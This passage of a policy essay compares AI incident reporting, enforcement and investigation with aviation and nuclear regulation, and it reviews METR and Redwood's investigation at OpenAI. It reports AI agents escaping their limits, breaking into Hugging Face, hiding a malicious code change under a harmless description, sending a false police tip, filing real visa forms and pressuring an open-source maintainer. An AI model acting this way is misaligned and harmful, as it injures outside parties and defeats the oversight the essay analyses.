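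ASRS offers pilots a promise not to suspend their licences, but AI engineers have no government licence to lose. They are more likely to fear being fired, being sued for revealing company secrets, or being unable to find work at another laboratory. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a serious danger, and requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. These protections help with grave warnings, but may not cover an engineer who reports a small but instructive mistake.

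Removing names would also protect people who report AI incidents less well than it protects pilots. A pilot who misheard a controller is one of hundreds of thousands of American pilots, and the event could have happened at many airports. A report that agents had used an internal software service as a message board during a cybersecurity test would identify OpenAI to anyone familiar with the case, and the team to anyone at OpenAI. Hiding the source would require removing so much technical detail that readers might no longer be able to learn from the report.

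The joint programmes for airline employees look more promising because they don't rely on secrecy from the employer. A committee of representatives from a developer, a government body and the staff could review engineers' reports, with the developer promising not to discipline anyone whose report the committee accepted. AI companies generally have no union to represent the staff, so employees would have to elect someone or choose an outside expert. An engineer might trust this committee less than a pilot trusts a union. Still, it would be relatively cheap to try, and a developer could start one without a new law if an agency agreed to take part.

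Companies will still write most of the important reports. They have the logs, and an engineer may see only a small part of an incident that involves hundreds of agents. Sometimes even the company doesn't know at first that it has an AI incident. In a comment on Accascina's article in CircleID, Justin Philip Flores described an agent called ROME, which escaped its limits at Alibaba. A firewall triggered an alert, and the training team assumed it was an ordinary security problem. They traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's records with those of the training run.

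### The White House's turn towards leniency

In autumn 2026, the US government sent companies conflicting signals about what would happen if they reported incidents. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI laboratories (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, described its demand for incident reports as a national security obligation but specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force nevertheless warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

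On 12 November the task force held a closed meeting and reportedly changed its approach. An unnamed official said it had urged federal agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, so that the companies would report serious incidents. Its officials thought the old standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. 金融界 reported this in Chinese in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026).

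The administration's more limited official statement treated reporting by AI developers and legal protection as separate subjects, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Members then discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The statement mentioned no such protection for the AI developers whose models might carry out the attacks.

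The official and the spokesperson may have been describing different parts of the same meeting. Either way, the administration has not published a text that a company could rely on. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* overstates the measure by calling it a 12-month safe harbour. As EconoTimes explained in *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), Reuters described a discussion of possible approaches, with no rule adopted and no new legal protection.

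The FAA can't use a pilot's report for enforcement because a published regulation forbids it, and changing that regulation would take a formal process. The task force, by contrast, gave agencies advice, which they can ignore and the White House can withdraw. Even if every federal agency followed it, the advice would not bind state attorneys general, the European Union or a judge hearing a private lawsuit. The published accounts of the advice also include none of the conditions that the FAA sets for airlines, such as stopping the violation and completing a fix.

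A company's lawyers would have other reasons to hesitate. The Federal Trade Commission hinted at legal action against AI companies over product safety a few days after the leading developers signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, according to 金融界. The commission's chair belongs to the task force and attended the November meeting. A week earlier, the Justice Department had created a group to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that this group is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force. So a company that reports to the task force in confidence can't be sure who else will see the report.

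The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from liability when they share certain technical information about cyber threats with one another or with the government. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The protection covers only the act of sharing, so a company can still be liable for the conduct it describes. OpenAI could probably use the law to share the network addresses its agents used, but it would be a poor defence for the decision to resume the tests.

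### The case for a trial, and why companies might still stay silent

GovAI bases its case for testing safe harbours partly on how companies responded to the summer's incidents. Companies voluntarily investigated some of them and drew concrete lessons, but the limited scope of those investigations left important questions open. A legal duty can make a company submit a form, but it is less effective at getting the company to explain, while the facts are still embarrassing, which warnings its staff misread.

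GovAI's other proposals, for compulsory reporting and independent investigation, answer an objection that Flores raised. Pilots report partly because they may be caught anyway. Controllers can see an aircraft stray into the wrong airspace, whereas the public learned of many AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. A company that expects no one to find out about an incident has little reason to report it in exchange for a waived penalty.

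A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities discover an incident the company hasn't reported, *F* the fine, and *C* the other costs of the news coming out, such as lost customers and lawsuits. If the company stays silent, its expected cost is *p*(*F* + *C*). If it reports and the regulator waives the fine, it pays *C* for certain. Reporting is therefore cheaper only when

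*C* < *pF* / (1 − *p*).

Suppose a company can avoid a $1 million fine by reporting an incident. If the incident has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered anyway, reporting saves the company money on average only if its other costs, in legal fees and lost business, are below about $111,000. With a 50 per cent chance, the limit rises to $1 million. A serious incident could easily cost a leading developer more than that.

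For a pilot, *C* is close to zero because NASA keeps the report confidential, so even a modest chance of being caught makes filing worthwhile. A company that reports under its own name has no such advantage. An extra penalty for concealment would help. If a company caught hiding an incident had to pay $10 million in total, a 10 per cent chance of discovery would make reporting worthwhile even if other costs reached about $1.1 million. The figures are invented, and companies also care about their reputation with governments and their own staff. But the calculation suggests that a safe harbour will accomplish little unless regulators can also discover incidents independently.

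### Would immunity reward carelessness?

If companies know that a prompt report will spare them a fine, they may spend less on preventing incidents. Aviation's experience only partly answers this concern, because a careless pilot is usually aboard the aircraft and has a powerful reason to avoid a crash, whatever the FAA does. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents escaped, much of the damage fell on Hugging Face. Waiving penalties is therefore riskier in AI, where they are one of the few consequences a developer faces for harming outsiders.

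The FAA's conditions for airlines reduce the danger. Under them, a developer would have to stop the activity, repair the fault and let someone check the repair, which could cost far more than a typical fine. Regulators could also exclude developers that had ignored an earlier warning. The Southwest case shows that a regulator too close to a company may accept its report and overlook the conditions. Publishing the number of disclosures accepted and fixes checked would make this easier to detect without exposing individual reports.

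Leniency is easier to justify for near misses than after someone has been hurt. If an agent reaches an outside network and a monitor stops it at once, the public gets a warning and loses little if no one is fined. A first trial of leniency could cover only near misses.

### Victims and civil lawsuits

The further objection that immunity leaves victims without redress applies only to safe harbours that block private lawsuits. The FAA's programmes limit what the FAA will do to a pilot or an airline, but injured passengers can still sue. The White House's reported advice also concerned only regulatory liability, so Hugging Face could still claim damages from OpenAI even if every regulator agreed to take no action.

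But this reply creates a problem for people who want candid reports. Hoefer notes that a report explaining what failed and what the engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Airlines have faced the same problem. In lawsuits over a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court gave limited protection to reports from an airline's employee programme. In lawsuits over a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another court refused to recognise a similar privilege. A company deciding whether to write a frank report can't know which approach a judge will take.

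American healthcare offers a possible compromise. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organisations, and injured patients generally can't use those analyses in court. Patients can still use the original medical records to prove what happened to them. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's explanation of why its safeguards failed, but not the agents' logs, the test instructions or the messages that staff exchanged at the time.

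Companies might respond by labelling every embarrassing document as part of a protected analysis, and hospitals and patients have fought in court over which documents qualify. The division would also disadvantage victims who lack the expertise to interpret millions of lines of agent activity. Hugging Face could probably interpret them, but someone whose medical or financial data an agent had copied would need an expert, and might never learn which company to sue unless the law also required the developer to notify the people affected.

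## Enforcing a duty to report

A California court can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident. The threat of a fine, like the offer of a safe harbour, works only if someone other than the developer, such as a victim, an employee or an inspector, can discover the incident.

Nuclear regulators have spent decades making it hard for plant operators to leave problems unreported. They have mostly succeeded, although the operator of one Ohio plant misled them for about half a year.

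### How the NRC finds out

Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants, usually at least two to a site. The plant must let these resident inspectors move around as freely as its regular employees, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. An inspector typically reads the control room's log, sits in on the morning meeting and then goes to look at the equipment.

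Inspectors also read the plant's corrective-action file. Federal rules require a plant to find and correct anything that could harm safety, so its staff record problems there, from a dripping valve to a failed pump. A plant may add thousands of entries a year, and the resident inspectors screen the new ones daily. An event that the plant should have reported to the NRC will usually appear in the file, because the engineers needed an entry to get the repair done.

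Plant computers continuously record pressures, temperatures and other readings. In all but the mildest declared emergencies, the plant must send selected readings directly to the NRC. A manager who wanted to hide a reactor trip would have to alter the log, the computer records and the fault file without either inspector noticing. Grid operators would also want to know why they had lost perhaps 1,000 megawatts in seconds.

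The NRC rarely fines a plant for one late report. It usually records a violation and checks that the plant has fixed the cause. In serious cases it can impose a civil penalty of more than $350,000 per violation per day, ban individuals from nuclear work, and suspend or revoke the plant's licence. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down, acting on a tip that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor generates nearly $1 million of electricity a day, so a long shutdown costs far more than most fines.

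### False answers from Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, whose near miss in 1977 had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, later became the best-known case of a plant misleading the NRC. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid, the NRC asked similar plants about the condition of theirs. It wanted those most at risk to inspect by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. It assured the NRC that its staff had inspected the lid in earlier years, but dried boric acid from leaking coolant had hidden part of the lid. The NRC agreed to a delay of nearly seven weeks.

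In March 2002, workers repairing the tubes found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only an inner lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

The plant stayed shut for two years. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, then a record, for violations that included giving it inaccurate information. FirstEnergy paid another $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution over false statements, and juries later convicted two former employees of misleading the agency.

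Resident inspectors had worked at Davis-Besse throughout, but their presence was not enough to catch the corrosion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have spotted it but had gathered inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. The false answers were discovered because the NRC had insisted that somebody look at the lid.

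Much of the checking in aviation is automatic. FAA software compares the radar tracks of aircraft and flags any that pass closer together than the rules allow. Newer airliners also carry recorders that keep the last 25 hours of at least 88 measurements, including speed, altitude and the position of the controls. If a pilot strays off course, a controller has probably seen it, and the co-pilot almost certainly has.

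### Who noticed the AI incidents

AI developers have no resident inspectors, and no system tracks their agents across the internet as radar tracks aircraft. Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies responsible.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected party learned of it | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face |
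| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 9 October | By 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | By late August | By late August | About a month after OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' websites | May | Probably late July | Unclear | Unclear |

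EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the dates of the visa applications. If Anthropic had caught the application in May and fixed the cause, it could probably have prevented the other 19.

The Philadelphia case has the most precise dates. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, claiming to have seen someone near the scene of an unsolved killing. The police system flagged it as spam, and no detective received it. The police did not know a machine had written it until Anthropic told them. They date that conversation to 7 October, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report gives 8 October.

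The Medicare and Gemini dates are less exact. OpenAI waited a month to report the Medicare breach, which was in the news by 23 September, so the company must have found it by late August. Bot Mutiny dates the Gemini test to May and the first press coverage to September. If Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, as Fischer and Presta report, it must have learned of the break-ins around late July.

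Only Hugging Face clearly caught the intruder before the developer did. It is a technology company with its own detection system, and hundreds of agents were attacking it. The quieter incidents looked like ordinary web traffic. In another case that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. If the agency had seen the query, it might reasonably have assumed that it came from a customer. Victims therefore can't reliably replace inspectors, and no table can include incidents that neither the victim nor the developer has noticed.

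Outside testers are more promising. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. The Office of Rep. Casar, in the US House of Representatives, described the worst case in a letter to Anthropic: an agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

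But the same correspondence shows how little an outsider can do without access. An NRC inspector with a similar question about a pump could read the log, but Rep. Casar's office later had to ask Anthropic a second time whether anyone had noticed odd activity before 23 July in the tests behind three earlier break-ins. The office also asked whether anyone had kept the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

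### Deadlines that start at discovery

Hoefer observes that the Philadelphia episode involves at least three clocks. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to tell the police. Under a law with California's 15-day deadline, which starts at discovery, the report would have been on time, if the law had covered the event at all. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been only six days late. Neither deadline would have applied to the 72 days before discovery, which made up almost nine-tenths of the delay.

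Such a deadline can make it cheaper for a company not to look for incidents. Suppose a developer can review the logs of a batch of tests for $50,000, with a one-in-five chance of finding a reportable incident, and each report costs it $1 million in repairs and bad publicity. The review then has an expected cost of $250,000. If the company skips the review and an outsider has a 10 per cent chance of discovering any incident, the expected cost is $20,000. The company would not have missed its deadline, which would start when the outsider told it about the incident.

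The answer changes if the law also requires the review. With a $1 million fine for skipping it and an even chance that an inspector would notice, the expected cost of not looking rises to $520,000. All these figures are invented, and they leave out a developer's own interest in finding faults before they grow. Anthropic found its three earlier break-ins by reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, according to ABC News. A deadline that runs from discovery penalizes a company for that kind of diligence but doesn't penalize a careless rival for failing to look.

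The NRC's 60-day deadline for written reports also starts at discovery. This causes less trouble at nuclear plants because their licences set a schedule for testing important equipment, and missing a test is itself a violation. An AI law could likewise require developers to review the records of high-risk tests within, say, 14 days. Anthropic would then have had to examine the Philadelphia run by 1 August. Its new tools could do much of this review, since they blocked all the incidents in its October report when Anthropic tried them on those cases.

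### Penalties and promises in the United States

California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, publishing certain false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or breaking their own published safety rules. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. From 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that spends billions on computing, these fines matter mostly because they come with an official finding of fault. The legal definitions also leave out nearly everything that happened in 2026, so the penalties have had little to apply to.

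California trusts companies to disclose their risks and gives government the power to check those disclosures, though the state is currently better equipped to accept them than to check them. Ziosi and colleagues support this approach but acknowledge that the state will need a stronger system for evaluating AI and enough information about serious incidents.

The White House's demand goes further than the states' requirements but is harder to enforce. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force called immediate disclosure "not optional", but the force set no penalty. A demand for immediate disclosure, like any other deadline, is also weak when the company hasn't looked for incidents. Anthropic had already briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, according to *Anthropic says Claude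 AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026), so the demand first applied to a company that was cooperating.

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a federal agency about something important, even if the statement is voluntary. FirstEnergy got into criminal trouble under this law. A developer therefore takes a serious legal risk by sending the government a false report, but may take none by sending nothing. Without a duty to report, this gives a nervous company another reason to say as little as possible.

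In September 2026 OpenAI pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days. The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026) describes this as the first such deadline an AI laboratory had set itself, and reports that OpenAI disclosed six new incidents alongside it. The pledge is stricter than California's 15-day limit and would have ruled out the month-long wait over Medicare. But outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI is keeping it. If the period starts when the company confirms an incident, a slow internal inquiry could still delay disclosure by weeks.

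Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company might well keep the commitment to protect its reputation, but a breach damages that reputation only if someone discovers it.

### The EU's first case

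The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can first demand documents and information, and can fine a company that doesn't respond or gives incomplete or misleading answers. It can then evaluate a model itself, and eventually order the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market.

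By early September the Commission had sent its first requests under these powers, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient and formally requested more. The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

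Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If proceedings find a breach, the fine could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. That is $300 million for every $10 billion of sales. A fine of that size is far more likely to influence a board than California's $1 million.

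The Commission could easily lose. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that officials may try to get around the exemption by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, an approach legal experts had already questioned in October. One of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover it.

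The duty to report is also uncertain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It is already doubtful whether an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, was reportable. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

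Even a successful case would leave the AI Office dependent on what companies tell it. Testing a model in December would not show the office what that model's agents had done in July, so it would need the original logs. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three policy organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the law's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Davis-Besse case supports their argument, because the NRC also put its questions in writing and believed the answers until workers examined the reactor lid.

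### Examiners inside AI companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November 2026 proposal that borrows from nuclear regulation, would place federal examiners inside the leading developers. Others want outside checks but don't specify who should do them. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation who now works at the oversight laboratory Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but said they underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification", according to Bot Mutiny.

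An examiner at an AI company could begin with the incident response team's alerts and notes, the company's closest equivalent to a nuclear plant's corrective-action file. In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the unauthorised message board, and the company let the evaluation run. An examiner who read the team's notes might have agreed with that decision, but the government would still have known of the message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and could have asked other developers to check for the same thing.

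Reading the file would show examiners only what the company's monitors had caught. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) puts the number of agents using the message board at around 1,200. No examiner could follow that many by eye, so examiners would need to run their own searches of the logs. They could also test the monitors by having a harmless agent try to leave its environment and seeing whether anyone noticed. The NRC tests plant security in a similar way, by staging mock attacks on each plant about every three years.

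Developers could object that examiners would be a security risk. A nuclear inspector who learns how a pump failed has learned little worth stealing, but an examiner at an AI company might see unreleased models, training methods or unpatched software flaws, all of which spies and competitors would want. Much of this risk is avoidable, because examiners checking for unreported incidents need logs and staff notes, not a copy of the model, and could read them on the company's premises using its machines. Logs from a cybersecurity test may still contain working attack methods, so examiners would need the vetting that governments use for other secret work.

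A government could fund examiners by charging developers fees. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and its annual fee has recently been about $5 million per reactor. There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If a government placed ten examiners in each of six companies at $500,000 apiece, they would cost $30 million a year, which the companies could easily cover. Hiring those 60 people would be harder, since anyone able to interpret the behaviour of hundreds of agents could probably earn much more working for a developer.

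For the same reason, examiners might grow too close to the companies they inspect. The NRC normally moves resident inspectors after seven years at a site, but officials well above them can also grow too close. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let FirstEnergy delay an inspection at Davis-Besse in large part to spare the company the cost. The FAA office that supervised Southwest Airlines was similarly lenient about the airline's missed inspections.

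The pool of AI experts is tiny. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* in November 2026, one of the people who wrote it had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers had gone to OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but they suggest that many examiners would inspect former colleagues or possible future employers. Barring examiners from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave the job would help, though it would make recruitment even harder. A government could also rotate examiners among the companies, but each developer would then have to accept an examiner who had just spent a year learning a rival's secrets and would later take its own secrets to the next company.

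## Investigating what happened

An inspector may discover an incident without learning why it happened. In American aviation, the NTSB investigates the cause, but AI has no equivalent body. The fullest outside account of the attack on Hugging Face comes from three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation.

### How the NTSB investigates

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely and nobody died. The NTSB's investigators had to deal with a powerful manufacturer, a missing record and an erased recording. Investigators of an AI incident could expect the same kinds of problems.

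The first task is to secure the evidence. An airline must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and all relevant records until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, people may move wreckage only to help the injured, protect the public or prevent further damage. The NTSB sends a team of specialists to the site under an investigator in charge, who can enter premises, copy records and have parts tested. The NTSB can also issue subpoenas. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, concludes that the event was probably a deliberate crime. After a door panel blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 near Portland in 2024, a schoolteacher found the panel in his garden. The cockpit voice recording was lost because the recorder kept only two hours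 of sound and nobody switched it off in time.

The investigator in charge then admits outside organisations as "parties". The NTSB can't employ an expert on every aircraft, so it borrows engineers from the companies that build and fly them. The FAA has a legal right to take part. Airlines, manufacturers and unions join only if the NTSB wants their technical knowledge. They may not send lawyers or insurers, must hand over what they find, and may not release information about the investigation. Their staff work in groups on subjects such as structures or maintenance records, and an NTSB investigator leads each group.

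Boeing's conduct tested these rules. Two months after the accident, the NTSB's chair told senators that Boeing had not supplied the names of the workers who dealt with the panel. Boeing then sent the names, but it never found a record of its staff removing the panel at the factory. After Boeing discussed the investigation with reporters in June 2024, the NTSB cut off its access to investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing.

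Each group writes a factual report without analysis, and the NTSB puts these reports in a public file. The NTSB also issues a preliminary report after about a month. In its preliminary report on the Alaska case, it said that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place appeared to have been missing when the aircraft left the factory.

Only the NTSB decides what the facts mean. The parties may submit their own conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the five board members vote in public on the "probable cause". In June 2025 the board attributed the missing bolts to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and listed the FAA's weak enforcement as a contributing factor.

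Finally, the board makes recommendations. When it addresses one to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, either giving a timetable for acting or explaining why it refuses. The public can read the reply. The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. In July 2026 its chair was urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

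### Prevention, blame and the courts

International investigations follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation between countries. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, and any proceedings that assign blame should be separate. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The operator's country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may each send a representative. Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than the investigation, unless an authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

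Investigators can still criticise a company by name, as they did Boeing, but their criticism carries no penalty and does not settle who must pay. American law also forbids anyone to use an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. In practice the ban covers the board's analysis and its finding of probable cause, while the factual reports can be used in court. NTSB investigators may testify about what they observed but not about their opinions. An injured passenger can therefore use the fact that the bolts were missing but must prove separately that Boeing was at fault.

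### The NRC's inspection teams

Nuclear investigations are usually faster, and the regulator runs them itself. After a significant event, the NRC estimates how much danger the plant was in and chooses one of three responses. A special inspection team is typically a few inspectors with a written charter listing what they must find out. An augmented team adds specialists from outside the local office. For the most serious events, the NRC can form an incident investigation team, whose members should have had no significant role in regulating the plant. Special inspections usually take days or weeks on site, and the report often follows within about two months.

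One weakness of this arrangement is that the NRC may have to investigate its own mistakes. It sent an augmented team to Davis-Besse within days after the corroded reactor lid was discovered, but the sharpest criticism of the NRC itself came from others. Plant staff also know that what they tell the team may lead the NRC to cite a violation. The charter is still worth copying for AI, because it lets the investigating body, rather than the company, decide which questions to ask.

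### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, had argued in late July 2026 for independent investigations of serious AI incidents. OpenAI invited it to examine the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

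Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began a two-day visit that evening. OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August, after they pointed out gaps in the data. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI let them examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. That excluded the agents' first unauthorised messages in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement listed seven questions, which covered:

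- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour, a question OpenAI added.

None of the seven concerned decisions by OpenAI's staff. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators had no mandate to examine it. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its repair plans.

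METR and Redwood secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and removed some details of how it had trained and used one model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

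The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, including more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits but did not pay the investigators a fee.

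One of the AI readers overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader failed to explain that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had lied. They also acknowledge that some records were incomplete or unreliable.

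In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) saw a paradox in this, since investigating more powerful AI may require relying on AI. An investigator could reduce the problem by giving the same records to models from several developers and comparing their answers. OpenAI would probably not want a competitor's service to process its confidential logs, but it could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

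### What a full inquiry would need

METR's July proposal called for much more access than its investigators received. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The table compares the proposal's requirements with what happened at OpenAI.

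| What METR says a full inquiry needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board |
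| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data, for example to count similar behaviour during training | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing, for the same reason |

The missing prototype was probably the most serious gap. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, and it preserved the evidence. But investigators can't question the model until someone arranges a safe way to run it.

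### Was the investigation independent?

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates, questions and data for an investigation of itself. In aviation, investigators decide whether a company may take part and can restrict its role if it breaks the rules, whereas OpenAI decided whether investigators could enter its building. If OpenAI had disliked their work, it could have declined to invite them back, or chosen somebody more accommodating after the next incident.

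The investigators write that they worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, but a secure budget and a legal right of entry would remove that pressure.

There is also a good case that the exercise set a useful precedent. OpenAI admitted outsiders during its own inquiry, gave them unredacted transcripts and supplied more data on request. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added 1,196, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender, which let them estimate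 how much was missing.

The results were unflattering to OpenAI. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator thezvi (2026) complained that the company's own report mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked reflection on its decisions and safety culture, but he found the outside report startling.

Other outside reviews have had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced broader access for evaluators.

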